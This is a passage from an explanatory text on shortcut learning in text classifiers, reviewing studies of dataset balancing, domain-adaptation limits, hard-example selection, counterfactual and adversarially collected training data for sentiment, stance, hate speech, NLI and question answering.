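Edits can also strengthen a shortcut. If an edit moves the spurious part by y·z_s, the covariance between that part and the label in the combined data is −z_s/2. The covariance is zero if the editor leaves the spurious part alone. If the editor moves it all the way to the opposite class (z_s = −2μ_s), the covariance is μ_s, the same as without edits. Moving it further in that direction makes the shortcut stronger than it was without edits.

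In NLI, correct edits could plausibly make negation a stronger shortcut. Suppose 50 hypotheses in a dataset contain "not", and 30 of them are contradictions. Editors then turn 100 entailed hypotheses into contradictions by inserting "not", because that is the quickest way. Contradictions now make up 130 of the 150 hypotheses with the word, or 87%, up from 60%. Joshi and He found a shift in this direction in real crowd-written edits.

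### How much balance is enough

One proposal for removing all shortcuts is to balance the training data until no single word predicts the label, so that p(y|w) is the same for every label y and word w. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this would leave some shortcuts in place, and that balancing much further would also remove useful information.

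Four training texts illustrate the first half of the argument: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the data is balanced for single words. A classifier can still memorise that the pair "very good" means positive, and then fail on "not very good". Balancing pairs would fix this example, but longer phrases raise the same problem.

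For the second half, Schwartz and Stanovsky use XOR, a function whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neither input alone predicts the output, but the two together determine it. Balancing the pairs means adding each one again with the opposite output, which leaves nothing to learn. The same happens with text if a developer balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest document. They leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing removes every shortcut and keeps enough of the signal.

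Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that removing every such correlation is desirable. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else is right to assume so. Balancing the training data to remove this correlation would remove a sensible default. The two-cue classifier had a similar loss, since the service words in ordinary reviews were a useful clue to the food. But Schwartz and Stanovsky also give an example of a default going wrong. A RoBERTa model trained on film reviews labeled "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" as positive with 99.99% confidence, though the surprise could have been pleasant or unpleasant. They would rather let models abstain in such cases than balance the words "great" and "surprise".

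This argument counts strongly against trying to remove every correlation, but only weakly against removing a particular shortcut that a developer expects to fail. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some shortcuts and improve generalisation.

Even for a single shortcut, full balance is often unnecessary. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a smoother version of the two-cue classifier, in which each cue is a noisy measurement instead of simply right or wrong. They divide the training data into four groups by label and by the value of the second cue, and calculate accuracy on a balanced test for 117,649 different mixes of the groups. Equal groups gave 92.1%. The best tenth of all mixes, many of them clearly unequal, gave at least 91.8%. For many starting mixes, moving straight towards equal groups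 was not the quickest way to improve accuracy. A developer who can collect only some of the counterexamples needed for full balance may therefore lose very little accuracy.

### No guarantee without a link between the two sources

All the gains so far depend on an assumption about the outside test, namely that the real feature predicts the label there as well as it did in training. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider a learner that has labelled examples from the training source and unlabelled ones from the outside source. They examine three conditions that might make learning possible:

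- the same input always has the same label in both sources (covariate shift)
- the unlabelled inputs from the two sources have similar distributions
- some single classifier among those the learner can choose from does well on both sources

The first condition seems the most natural for text, but even combined with either one of the others, it doesn't guarantee accuracy on the outside test. For example, suppose the data are points on a line, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The training data contains only odd points, which are all negative, and the outside test contains only even points, which are all positive. The labelling rule is the same in both sources, and because odd and even points alternate, a classifier that can only cut the line in two can barely distinguish the two distributions. Yet the training data, which has only negative labels, gives a learner no basis for predicting "positive".

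The proof compares this with a second world in which the even points are negative too. The labelled training data and the unlabelled test points are the same in both worlds, so the learner can't distinguish them. Any classifier's error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so its error rate is at least 50% in at least one of them. Neither more training data nor a better algorithm helps.

The second and third conditions together are sufficient. For any classifier h that the learner can choose, an earlier result gives

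|error outside − error in training source| ≤ λ + d

where λ is the smallest total error that any one available classifier makes on the two sources, and d measures the distance between their unlabelled inputs. Making the training data harder changes the training source, so it can change both terms in either direction. Reviews with one praised target and one criticised target may well be further from ordinary hotel reviews than the original data was.

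Giving more weight to the training examples that most resemble the outside test isn't safe either. Another of Ben-David and colleagues' constructions, given here with illustrative numbers, shows why. The training points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and are negative between 0.7 and 0.9 and positive elsewhere. The classifier must label points positive below some threshold and negative above it, so the best threshold is 0.7. If the outside test contains only positive points above 0.9, this classifier gets all of them wrong, and extra weight on the training points above 0.9 corrects every answer. But if those outside points are negative, the original classifier gets them all right and the reweighted one gets them all wrong. The developer sees the same training data and the same unlabelled test points in both cases.

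These theorems are about what can be guaranteed, so they don't imply that harder data usually fails. They also apply only to a learner without labelled examples from the outside source. With even a small labelled sample of hotel reviews, a developer might be able to tell which of the two situations they are in.

### When to keep the hard examples

A developer who selects examples from an existing pool faces a different question: given far more labelled texts than necessary, which should the classifier train on? Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, answer it for a perceptron, a classifier that adds up weighted inputs and reports the sign. A "teacher" perceptron labels random inputs, and a "student" tries to recover the teacher's weights. A briefly trained probe model first scores each example by its margin

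m = J · (y·x)

where J is the probe's weight vector. A small margin means that the example is close to the probe's decision boundary, or on the wrong side of it, and so counts as hard.

In theory, when there are many examples relative to the number of weights, training on the hard ones gives a more accurate model than training on a random subset of the same size. When examples are scarce, hard ones are worse than a random subset and easy ones are better. This is because easy examples show roughly where the boundary between classes lies, while hard examples fix its exact position, which helps little until the model has found the rough one. Sorscher and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained an image classifier on subsets of CIFAR-10. They also found that a pretrained image model fine-tuned on only 10% of CIFAR-10 matched or beat one fine-tuned on all of it. Pretraining may therefore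 reduce the number of examples needed before hard ones become more useful, which would matter for text classifiers, though this experiment used images.

The benefit depends heavily on how well the probe measures difficulty. If the probe's weights point 10 degrees away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues, more pessimistically, that selecting examples by such difficulty scores is generally unsuitable for keeping 30% of the data or less.

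In *Hard Way, The Only Way*, Dohmatob (2026) studies linear classifiers with N inputs and P training examples. If P is much larger than N, the training labels follow the same rule as the test labels, and the difficulty score is perfect, the best strategy is to keep only about 2N examples from a thin band near the boundary. The error is then about 0.23·N/P. With 40 inputs and 4,000 examples, that means keeping about 80 examples and getting an error of about 0.23%. Keeping the hardest examples is almost as good, with an error of about 0.27·N/P. If P is much smaller than N, it is best to keep the easiest 54% of examples with a perfect score and all of them with a poor one.

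Dohmatob proves the improvement at large P only for squared loss, where the error from training on all the data shrinks only as √(N/P). In Sorscher and colleagues' perceptron model, the error shrinks as N/P even without selection. Text classifiers normally use a loss based on log-probabilities, so they may not have the slow rate that selection improves in Dohmatob's theorem.

Correct labels matter at least as much as plentiful data. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) analyses training labels that may follow a different rule from the test labels. With abundant data and an excellent difficulty score, it is best to keep hard examples if the two rules match and easy ones if they differ. Slightly different rules disagree mostly near the decision boundary, so a disproportionate share of the wrong labels fall on hard examples. In simulations that combined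 little or much data with good or poor labels, selecting hard examples beat training on everything only when data was plentiful and labels were good. For text, differing annotation conventions could cause the same problem.

None of these models of selection includes a shortcut that works in training and fails on the test. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) describes the effects of data selection on datasets with hidden biases as underexplored. In the two-cue example, the classifier trained on the original 1,000 reviews misclassifies only the 100 in which the service words mislead. Selecting by error therefore finds the counterexamples without anyone having to identify the shortcut. Keeping the full training set and counting those 100 reviews three times makes the food words outweigh the service words, which raises shifted accuracy from 50%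 to 80%. Counting them twice isn't enough. Training on those 100 reviews alone would teach the classifier to reverse the meaning of the service words, and it would score 10% on the original test.

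## Training on texts with several targets or broken confounds

In the two-cue example, reviews like "The food was stale but the waiters were charming" taught the classifier to rely on the words about the food. Researchers have tried this kind of training with real reviews, tweets and hateful posts. The best-known experiment, on restaurant reviews, is weaker evidence than it first appears. A less famous experiment on political tweets provides considerably better evidence, because other people collected the outside test data.

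### An altered restaurant test

The restaurant experiment dates from 2020, when fine-tuned BERT models were the best available. Xing and colleagues started with the SemEval 2014 restaurant test. Each of its 1,120 items pairs a sentence with one target. The sentiments in a sentence usually agree, so in only 122 items does the target's sentiment differ from that of every other target in the sentence. BERT-PT, a version of BERT with extra pretraining on reviews, scored 86.70% on the whole test and 63.93% on those 122 items. With so few items, the second figure has a margin of error of more than 8 points.

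To get a bigger sample, they wrote a program that makes up to three altered versions of each item:

- **Reverse the target.** "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries" becomes "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries", and the correct label for the burgers changes to negative.
- **Reverse the others.** The fries become soggy and the label for the burgers stays positive. If another target already has the opposite sentiment, the program exaggerates it, so that poor service becomes extremely poor.
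- **Add opposed targets.** The program appends one to three phrases from other reviews, such as "service is severely slow", whose sentiment is opposite to the target's.

To reverse a sentiment, the program substitutes an antonym with the same part of speech, or inserts "not" if none is suitable. It then changes "and" to "but" where necessary. Two native speakers accepted about 92% of the sentences as fluent and 95% as having the intended sentiments, and annotators repaired the rest. In one laptop review that needed repair, praise for a light machine had become a complaint about a dark one. The restaurant half of the resulting aspect robustness test set (ARTS) has 3,530 sentences: the 1,120 originals, 846 with the target reversed, 444 with the others reversed and 1,120 with added targets.

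Under the accompanying aspect robustness score, an item counts as correct only if the classifier labels the original and every altered version correctly. BERT fell from 83.04% accuracy on the original test to 54.82% on this score, and BERT-PT fell from 86.70% to 59.29%. A 2018 gated convolutional network without BERT-style pretraining fell from 76.96% to 13.12%. Xing and colleagues also trained a BERT model that was given the sentence but not the target. It scored 80.62% on the original test, only 2.4 points below ordinary BERT, and 10.89% on the robustness score.

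The sentence-only result is convincing evidence that the original test hardly checks whether a classifier attends to the target. The other drops are harder to interpret, because each compares ordinary accuracy with the strict score, which requires a classifier to get every version of an item right. An item has 3.15 versions on average. Suppose the alterations don't affect a classifier's accuracy, so it is right on 83.04% of every kind of version, and its mistakes on different versions of an item are independent. Its strict score would be about 56. Real mistakes overlap, since the versions share most of their words, so a classifier unaffected by the alterations would score between 56 and 83.

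Ordinary accuracy gives a better idea of the loss. Combining BERT's results on the four kinds of sentence gives 77.1% on all 3,530, a drop of 6 points, compared with 28 using the strict score. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis through Non-counterfactual Augmentations*, did the same calculation for BERT-PT and got 80.71%, also a drop of 6 points. The strict score is still useful for comparing classifiers, since it gives no credit for getting one version right by luck, but the difference between it and ordinary accuracy is not a drop in accuracy.

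The drops differ widely across the three changes. BERT loses 27 points when the program reverses the sentiment toward the target (from 90.07% on the originals of those items to 63.00%), 8 points when it reverses the sentiment toward the other targets, and 4 when it adds targets with the opposite sentiment. A later RoBERTa model in *DINER* (2024) shows a similar pattern, with scores of 64.06%, 82.66% and 83.48% on the three kinds of altered sentence, in the same order.

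This doesn't quite fit the confounding explanation. "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries" and "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries" both set the burgers against everything else in the sentence, so a classifier that relies on the fries should fail on both. Part of the difficulty probably comes from the altered words next to the target, which are unusual antonyms or inserted negations. But the other targets also affect BERT. When the program both reversed the sentiment toward the existing ones and added new ones, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.44% to 76.58%, and the sentence-only model's fell to 11.94%.

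### Training on reviews where the targets disagree

Xing and colleagues then used the MAMS dataset to test whether harder training data would help. Jiang, Chen and colleagues built MAMS from the same collection of New York restaurant reviews that SemEval had used (*A Challenge Dataset and Effective Models for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, 2019). Three researchers marked the targets in each sentence and the sentiment towards each one, then kept only the sentences that had at least two targets with different sentiments.

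A sentence-only classifier gets at least one target wrong in every sentence that remains. With 2.62 targets per sentence on average, its accuracy can't exceed about 62%. The sentence-only BERT scored 49.25%.

| Classifier | Restaurant training, restaurant test | Same, strict score | MAMS training, MAMS test | Same, strict score | MAMS training, strict score on restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
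| BERT | 83.04 | 54.82 | 84.51 | 61.38 | 62.77 |
| BERT-PT | 86.70 | 59.29 | 85.10 | 64.37 | 62.77 |
| Gated network | 76.96 | 13.12 | 66.02 | 32.93 | 18.48 |
| Sentence-only BERT | 80.62 | 10.89 | 49.25 | 10.48 | 12.95 |

Xing and colleagues observe that the classifiers trained and tested on MAMS drop by less, and conclude that a more challenging training set can make models more robust. BERT's drop is 23 points instead of 28. But by this reasoning the sentence-only model also became much more robust, since its drop shrank from 70 points to 39. That model is still not given the target, and its strict score is slightly lower than before. Its drop shrank only because it started from 49.25% instead of 80.62%.

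A high strict score is also easier to get on MAMS, because fewer of its sentences qualify for the first two changes, leaving an average of 2.89 versions per item. If we again make the artificial assumption that the alterations do no harm and mistakes are independent, BERT's strict score would be about 56 on the restaurant test and 62 on MAMS. The actual scores were 54.82 and 61.38, so BERT's advantage on MAMS could come entirely from having fewer versions to get right and a slightly higher starting accuracy. For BERT-PT, the predicted scores are about 64 and 63, but the actual scores were 59.29 and 64.37, so training on MAMS does seem to have helped that model.

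The last column of the table is better evidence because it uses the same altered restaurant test as the second column. Training on MAMS instead of the ordinary reviews raises BERT's strict score by 8 points, BERT-PT's by 3.5 and the gated network's by 5. The sentence-only model, which isn't given the target, gains only 2. These gains are roughly what we would expect if MAMS trains classifiers to use the target.

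However, the training sets differ in size as well as in whether the targets disagree. MAMS has 11,186 training examples and the restaurant set has 3,452. Jiang and colleagues had made a smaller version of MAMS, with 3,608 examples, to allow a fair comparison between the two datasets. On the MAMS test, BERT scored 79.4% after training on the small version and 82.2% after training on the full one. That difference of nearly 3 points in ordinary accuracy could easily be larger on the strict score, so size might explain a good part of BERT's 8-point gain. Xing and colleagues report no results for the small version.

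The label proportions also differ. About 45% of the MAMS training examples are neutral, compared with 17.5% of the original restaurant test, so a classifier trained on MAMS may answer "neutral" too often on ordinary reviews. The study doesn't report the accuracy of the MAMS-trained classifiers on the unaltered restaurant test, which would help show whether this happens. BERT's accuracy there must be at least 62.77%, its strict score, because an item passes the strict score only if the original is also classified correctly. BERT trained on ordinary reviews reaches 83.04%, so training on MAMS could have lowered accuracy by up to about 20 points or raised it.

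Even a good result there would be limited evidence about shifted data. Both datasets come from the same collection of reviews, so the restaurants and writing style don't change much. The altered test measures whether training on natural sentences with opposed targets helps on artificial ones.

### Training on the output of the program that made the test

The biggest improvement came from running the alteration program on the ordinary training reviews and adding the altered reviews to the training set. BERT's strict score on the restaurant test rose from 54.82 to 74.82, compared with 62.77 with training on MAMS. Xing and colleagues attribute the gain to the program's comprehensive coverage of ways to change the other targets.

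The classifiers may instead have learned patterns in how the program writes sentences, and the sentence-only model's results are good evidence for this. Its strict score rose from 10.89 to 45.80 on restaurants and from 17.40 to 53.92 on laptops. The laptop score is higher than the 50.94 of an ordinary BERT model that sees the target but was trained only on the original laptop reviews. The sentence-only model never sees the target, so it must have found some other way to tell which part of the sentence decides the label. It could easily have used position, because the program always puts the opposed phrases at the end. A classifier that ignores whatever follows the last "but" would label many of those sentences correctly, though it would do badly on real reviews that mention the target last.

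This doesn't mean that all of BERT's 20-point gain is an artefact, but the altered test can't tell us how much of it is.

Liu, Ding and colleagues did measure accuracy on unaltered reviews, averaging five runs of RoBERTa-large. When they added versions with the target reversed to the ordinary training reviews, the model's strict score on the ARTS restaurant test rose by 4.8 points, from 59.48 to 64.29. Its ordinary accuracy on that test rose by only 0.5 points, and its accuracy on the original test fell from 86.73% to 85.80%. For laptops, the strict score rose by 2.5 points, while ordinary accuracy fell by 0.7 points on ARTS and by 1.3 on the original test. The reversed examples therefore look clearly helpful only if the strict score is considered alone.

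They had more success with phrases about other targets. These phrases are opposed in sentiment to the target, and the program places them before the original sentence half of the time and after it otherwise, which removes the most obvious positional habit. The training loss for an original text x and its altered version x′ is

−log p(y|x) − log p(y|x′) + α · KL(p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x′))

The last term measures how much the classifier's probabilities change when the irrelevant phrases appear, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes that change. With this loss, accuracy on the restaurant reviews rose from 86.73% to 87.63% on the original test and from 81.33% to 82.79% on ARTS. The gains are small, and because the method changes both the data and the loss, they can't be attributed to the extra examples alone. Still, the gain on the original test shows that breaking the confound doesn't have to lower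 accuracy on ordinary reviews.

A language model can now write such examples from scratch. In *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs*, Liskowski and Jankowski (2026) first choose the targets and sentiments, such as positive for battery life, negative for price and neutral for customer service, then have a model write a text that fits. A developer can use this method to make opposed sentiments as common as agreeing ones, in any subject area and in varied styles. Because they combine these texts with 17 public datasets, their results can't isolate the effect of the opposed sentiments. They also found that training on more varied data can lower accuracy on the SemEval tests, partly because the datasets use different definitions of neutral. The same problem may affect classifiers trained on MAMS.

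On the original restaurant test, off-the-shelf GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since superseded, scored 87.19% and 87.90%. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 89.87%. These results are barely better than BERT-PT's 86.70% from 2019. They also can't show that the large models base their answers on the right target, because a classifier that isn't given the target scores above 80% on this test.

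### Tweets with two opposed stances

Stance detection is the task of deciding whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a target, which the text may not mention. It differs from sentiment analysis because a text's tone may not match its position on the target. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supports the policy.

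*Guiding Computational Stance Detection with Expanded Stance Triangle Framework* (Liu, Yap and colleagues, 2023) discusses a tweet whose author believes in science and wears a mask to protect others. The author is in favour of wearing masks, presumably in favour of Dr Fauci, against the claim that covid is a hoax, and has no stance on compact discs. A classifier trained in the usual way labelled the tweet "favour" for all four targets.

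The SemEval 2016 training set has 2,914 tweets about five targets, such as atheism and the legalisation of abortion. Each tweet appears with only one target, so a model can learn to predict the stance from the tweet alone. Liu, Yap and colleagues therefore took tweets that don't mention their assigned target and used a parser to extract the noun phrases. Linguistic annotators labelled the author's stance towards things the tweet does mention, and the researchers kept those where it was the opposite of the original stance. For example, a tweet against abortion is in favour of unborn children. This produced 1,500 new tweet-target pairs from existing tweets.

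They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the original data, on the enriched data alone, and on both. The scores below are macro F1, in percent. The last column gives scores for a model trained on data from the same source as the test data.

| Test | Original data | Enriched data only | Both | Trained on the test's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval 2016, same five targets | 68.5 | 68.6 | 70.5 | 68.5 |
| SemEval 2016, Donald Trump | 41.3 | 64.4 | 68.9 | – |
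| P-Stance (three US politicians) | 34.5 | 47.8 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| VAST (many subjects) | 40.8 | 62.8 | 63.5 | 73.8 |
| Tweet-COVID (pandemic policy) | 35.8 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 74.7 |

With the original data, the scores on new targets are not much better than guessing would give on balanced labels. Adding the enriched data raises all four of these scores by 15 to 28 points and the in-distribution score by 2, which narrows the gap between them. The target drop (how far the model scores below one trained on the outside source) falls from 33 points to 10 on VAST and from 39 to 19 on Tweet-COVID.

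This is the best evidence so far in favour of harder data. Other researchers built the VAST and Tweet-COVID tests from different material, so a classifier couldn't do well on them by learning these annotators' habits. The amount of data doesn't explain the improvement well either. Training on the enriched data alone gives most of the improvement, and that set is barely larger than the original even if each pair counts as two examples. As few as 600 enriched examples noticeably raised scores on these outside tests.

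Liu, Yap and colleagues also tested whether enriched training makes the classifier use the target more. They compared its predictions with and without the target in the input and found a larger difference after enriched training. Enriched training also helped BERTweet, a model pretrained on tweets, raising its F1 on VAST from 38.3 to 57.6. An older network without such pretraining gained less than 6 points on three of the four outside tests, which suggests that the enriched examples work partly by helping a pretrained model use knowledge it already has.

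The experiment can't show whether the gain comes from the opposition between the two stances, the wider variety of targets or both. The enriched data replaces five targets with hundreds, and a classifier trained on that many should do better on Joe Biden or school closures whether or not the stances in each pair disagree. The obvious control is another 1,500 pairs in which the author has the same stance towards both targets.

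Data for testing this remains scarce. According to *LASTIST* (2025), multi-target stance detection has received little attention because there are few good datasets with several labelled targets per text, and most of those are in English.

### Hate speech with every combination equally common

In the stance data, each pair broke the link between the tweet and its label. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) tried to break many more links at once. In real hate speech, certain insults are strongly associated with certain groups, such as comparisons to terrorists with Muslims. A classifier that has seen a phrase used only about certain groups may fail to recognise it when it is used about others.

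U-PLEAD contains about 364,000 artificial posts built from phrases in PLEAD, a dataset of posts in which annotators had marked phrases as, for example, a target, a threat or a dehumanising comparison. In U-PLEAD, each phrase is equally common with every target and in every class of post. A formal grammar determines the combination of phrases, one language model drafts a post, and a second improves it. Many of the posts are deliberately implausible, because limiting them to plausible combinations would bring back the associations between phrases, targets and classes.

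In a first experiment, Calabrese and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter language model, to find threatening phrases. They used training samples of similar size and measured the F1 score, in percent, of each version of the model on both kinds of post.

| Trained on | PLEAD test | U-PLEAD test |
|---|---|---|
| PLEAD | 73.82 | 56.60 |
| U-PLEAD | 73.02 | 76.05 |

Balanced training lowers the score on real posts by 0.8 points and raises it on artificial ones by 19. The loss on real posts may be overstated, because PLEAD's annotators marked only one harmful phrase in posts that had several, so some of the apparent false alarms were real threats. The model trained on PLEAD, by contrast, detected "should be shot" in one hateful post and missed the same phrase in another.

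The results were different for classifying whole posts. The researchers replaced 75% of the PLEAD training set with balanced posts, keeping the total size the same, and tested the models on about 10,600 new artificial posts with phrases or combinations that U-PLEAD doesn't contain. On these, Gemma's F1 rose from 46.2 to 49.2 and a Llama model's rose from 46.8 to 49.5. On real posts, the same replacement lowered the score by about 12%.

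Calabrese and colleagues attribute the loss to the design of the data. If every phrase is equally common in every class, no phrase predicts the class, so a model that learns only a label for the whole post has little to learn from. Schwartz and Stanovsky give a very similar warning on theoretical grounds, that enough balancing removes the useful signal along with the shortcuts.

Models that first mark the phrases and then derive the class from fixed rules lost less than 2% on real posts, because a word such as "kill" still counts as a threat in every context, even when it doesn't predict the class. They gained 2.5 to 3.4 points on the artificial test. But training them on balanced posts without any real ones lowered the score on real posts by nearly 30%. They also did worse on the parts of the artificial test where someone objects to a hateful remark, because they had become better at spotting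 the remark and so were more likely to call the objection hateful.

The same two language models wrote the artificial test and the balanced training data, so some of the 3-point gain could come from familiarity with their style. In a sample of 800 posts, an expert agreed with only 76% of the class labels. The gain on whole posts is too small for me to count as evidence of better performance on a new platform.

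### Setting the strength of the confound directly

None of these experiments varies how much the confound changes between training and test. Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, do so by choosing which examples to include. Let y be the label, z the confound, and

b = P(y = 1 | z = 1)

They set b separately for the training and test data, to values from 0.1 to 0.9, and keep the overall shares of y and z the same in both. They don't change any texts or labels.

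In their Twitter data, y is whether a user lives in New York or Los Angeles and z is the user's gender, and every combination starts with the same number of users. If b for men is 0.9 in training, 90% of the men and 10% of the women live in New York, so a classifier can use words typical of men to predict New York. If b is 0.1 in the test data, the same words lead it to the wrong city. With equal numbers of men and women, the correlation between gender and city is 2b − 1, so it goes from +0.8 to −0.8, a shift of 1.6.

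On the Twitter data, keeping equal numbers of texts from each of the four groups and discarding the rest beat ordinary logistic regression by about 20 points under large shifts. When the correlation was the same in training and test, ordinary training was more accurate, as in the two-cue example.

Balancing by discarding examples also wastes data. At b = 0.9, each of the two smallest groups makes up 5% of the training set, so the balanced version keeps 20% of it. On IMDb film reviews, where the confound was whether the film was horror, the groups were so unequal that very little data remained. Balancing scored about 10 points below the other methods there, and ordinary training lost little because horror films were too rare to matter much. Whether balancing helps depends on how strong the confound is and how much data is left.

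An alternative keeps all the data and changes the model. Landeiro and Culotta give the classifier the confound as an extra input during training, then average over its possible values when predicting:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|x, z) · p(z)

Because the extra input accounts for gender, the classifier puts less weight on words that only indicate gender. A strong version of this adjustment did about as well as balancing under large shifts on Twitter and lost only about 2 points when there was no shift. It was also among the most robust methods on the film reviews, where balancing failed.

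Both methods require a record of the confound for every training text. Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) had no such record in *Topics to Avoid*, where they trained a classifier to identify the native language of people writing in English on Reddit. It scored 52.5% on posts from forums about Europe and 25.7% on posts from other forums, largely because it had learned to rely on topics, such as mentions of Helsinki in posts by Finns. Their solution also changed the model. They estimated the topics from the words and trained the classifier to discard information about them.

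Landeiro and Culotta tested a naturally occurring confounding shift by predicting Canadian politicians' parties from their speeches in Parliament, with membership of the governing party as the confound. The Liberals governed during the 36th Parliament and the Conservatives during the 39th, so a classifier trained on the earlier one could treat the language of government as a sign that a speaker was Liberal. Each politician added to the training data from the later Parliament was a counterexample. With five counterexamples, balancing beat the other methods by 5 to 15 points, even though it discarded most of the earlier data. With 58, the adjusted model overtook it. By the end of the experiment, with 191, ordinary logistic regression had caught up with balancing, and the adjusted model was about 1 point ahead of both.

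## Trials of examples written to fool a model

Landeiro and Culotta could correct for gender or party because they knew which confound to look for. People who try to fool a classifier look for anything it gets wrong, so they don't need to know the confound in advance. The developer adds the examples they write to the training data. Training on these examples usually makes a classifier better at other examples written to fool a model, but it is much less clear whether it helps on ordinary text from a new source. In the best-controlled trial, training on examples that had fooled a model gave lower scores on most outside tests than training on ordinary examples.

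### How the writing works

The basic procedure is the one described earlier for Adversarial NLI. A writer tries to fool a live model, and other people check the writer's label when the model disagrees with it. Writers usually earn a bonus for each success, so without this check the easiest way to earn it would be to give wrong labels. The developer then trains a new model on the old and new examples, and writers try to fool that one. Researchers call each pass a round.

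An early trial dealt with dialogue safety, the task of detecting offensive messages in conversations. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) started with a BERT classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowd workers earned game points, which had no cash value, for writing messages that they considered offensive but the classifier accepted as safe. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one. Each of the three rounds produced 1,000 offensive messages.

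For comparison, workers also wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a model. In samples of 100 messages, 13% of these ordinary messages contained profanity, but none of the first-round adversarial ones did. The adversarial messages used negation more often (23% against 12%), as well as figurative language (19% against 11%), such as calling people snakes in the grass.

Dinan and colleagues mixed each set with nine times as many harmless messages and trained a classifier on the mixture together with the Wikipedia comments. The table gives F1 for the offensive label, in percent.

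| Training data | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary messages | Messages written to fool a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments only | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| With ordinary messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| With adversarial messages | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The score of zero arises because every offensive message in the last test had to fool that classifier. Adversarial training scores 26 points higher than ordinary training on the last test and about 4 points lower on each of the others. The Wikipedia column is the fairer comparison, since both classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments. There, 29% of the comments that the adversarially trained classifier flagged were harmless, compared with 18% for the ordinarily trained one. The workers wrote only offensive messages that the classifier had accepted, so their examples all pushed it towards flagging more. Later projects mostly avoided this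 by asking for examples of every label.

### Adversarial NLI as training data

Nie and colleagues applied the method to natural language inference on a much larger scale, with 162,865 training examples over three rounds. In the second and third rounds, the writers faced a model picked at random from several copies of RoBERTa, so that they couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy. Fewer than one in ten of all the examples both fooled the model and passed the label checks.

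Nie and colleagues trained one RoBERTa model on SNLI and MNLI, and another on a set of the same size in which adversarial examples replaced some of the ordinary ones. The replacement raised accuracy on the three adversarial rounds by 25, 18 and 9 points, but changed accuracy on SNLI and MNLI by 0.1 points or less. The SNLI and MNLI results are weak evidence about shifted data, because both models had trained on examples from those datasets.

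Some better evidence comes from challenge tests built by other researchers. Adding Adversarial NLI to RoBERTa's other training data raised accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, and on antonyms by 4 to 5 points. Accuracy on negation, word overlap, sentence length and spelling errors changed by less than 1 point. The model therefore improved most on a kind of problem that Adversarial NLI's writers had often posed, since numbers mattered in 38% of the first round's development examples and 32% of the second's. The comparison doesn't control for the amount of training data, but extra data alone is unlikely to explain a gain so concentrated in one skill.

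Nie and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on Adversarial NLI alone. It scored about 86% on MNLI, compared with 91% for a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI and MNLI, which together have almost six times as many examples as Adversarial NLI. It averaged only 52% on the Adversarial NLI test, because that test consists entirely of examples that had fooled earlier models. Its accuracy gap is about −34 points.

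### A randomised trial in question answering

Unlike the experiments above, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) assigned writers at random to fool a model or to write normally. It therefore isolates the effect of the writing method better than any of the classification studies in this section. However, the trial concerns question answering, not text classification. The model reads a passage and a question, and marks the words in the passage that answer the question.

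The passages were the first 100 words of 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The researchers randomly assigned workers to try to fool BERT, try to fool a model called ELECTRA, or write questions with no model present. All three groups used the same passages, wrote five questions for each and earned a base rate of $0.75 per passage. Workers in the first two groups earned another $0.15 for every question that fooled the model, so they could double their pay. Other workers checked about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers discarded all the questions from anyone who had written too many invalid ones. In all, 741 people wrote more than 150,000 questions, at a cost of about $50,000.

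The researchers then built three training sets from the passages on which BERT had failed at least once. The first set contained the questions that had fooled BERT. For each passage, the second set contained the same number of questions as the first, chosen at random from all five written about that passage. The third contained the same number again, chosen at random from those written about the passage by the writers who had no model. All three sets covered the same passages and had about 11,300 training questions each, so neither the choice of passages nor the amount of data can explain a difference between them. The researchers built three more sets in the same way for ELECTRA.

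They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set. The outside tests included three earlier sets of adversarial questions from *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) and 12 existing datasets on subjects from news to biology. The table gives the percentage of RoBERTa's answers that exactly matched the recorded ones after fine-tuning on the BERT sets. The last row is the unweighted average of the 12 published scores.

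| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random questions from the same writers | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions that fooled BERT | 49.2 | 48.0 | 42.9 |
| New random questions from writers trying to fool BERT | 64.9 | 70.3 | 67.0 |
| New ordinary questions | 67.9 | 72.5 | 74.4 |
| Earlier questions that fooled RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
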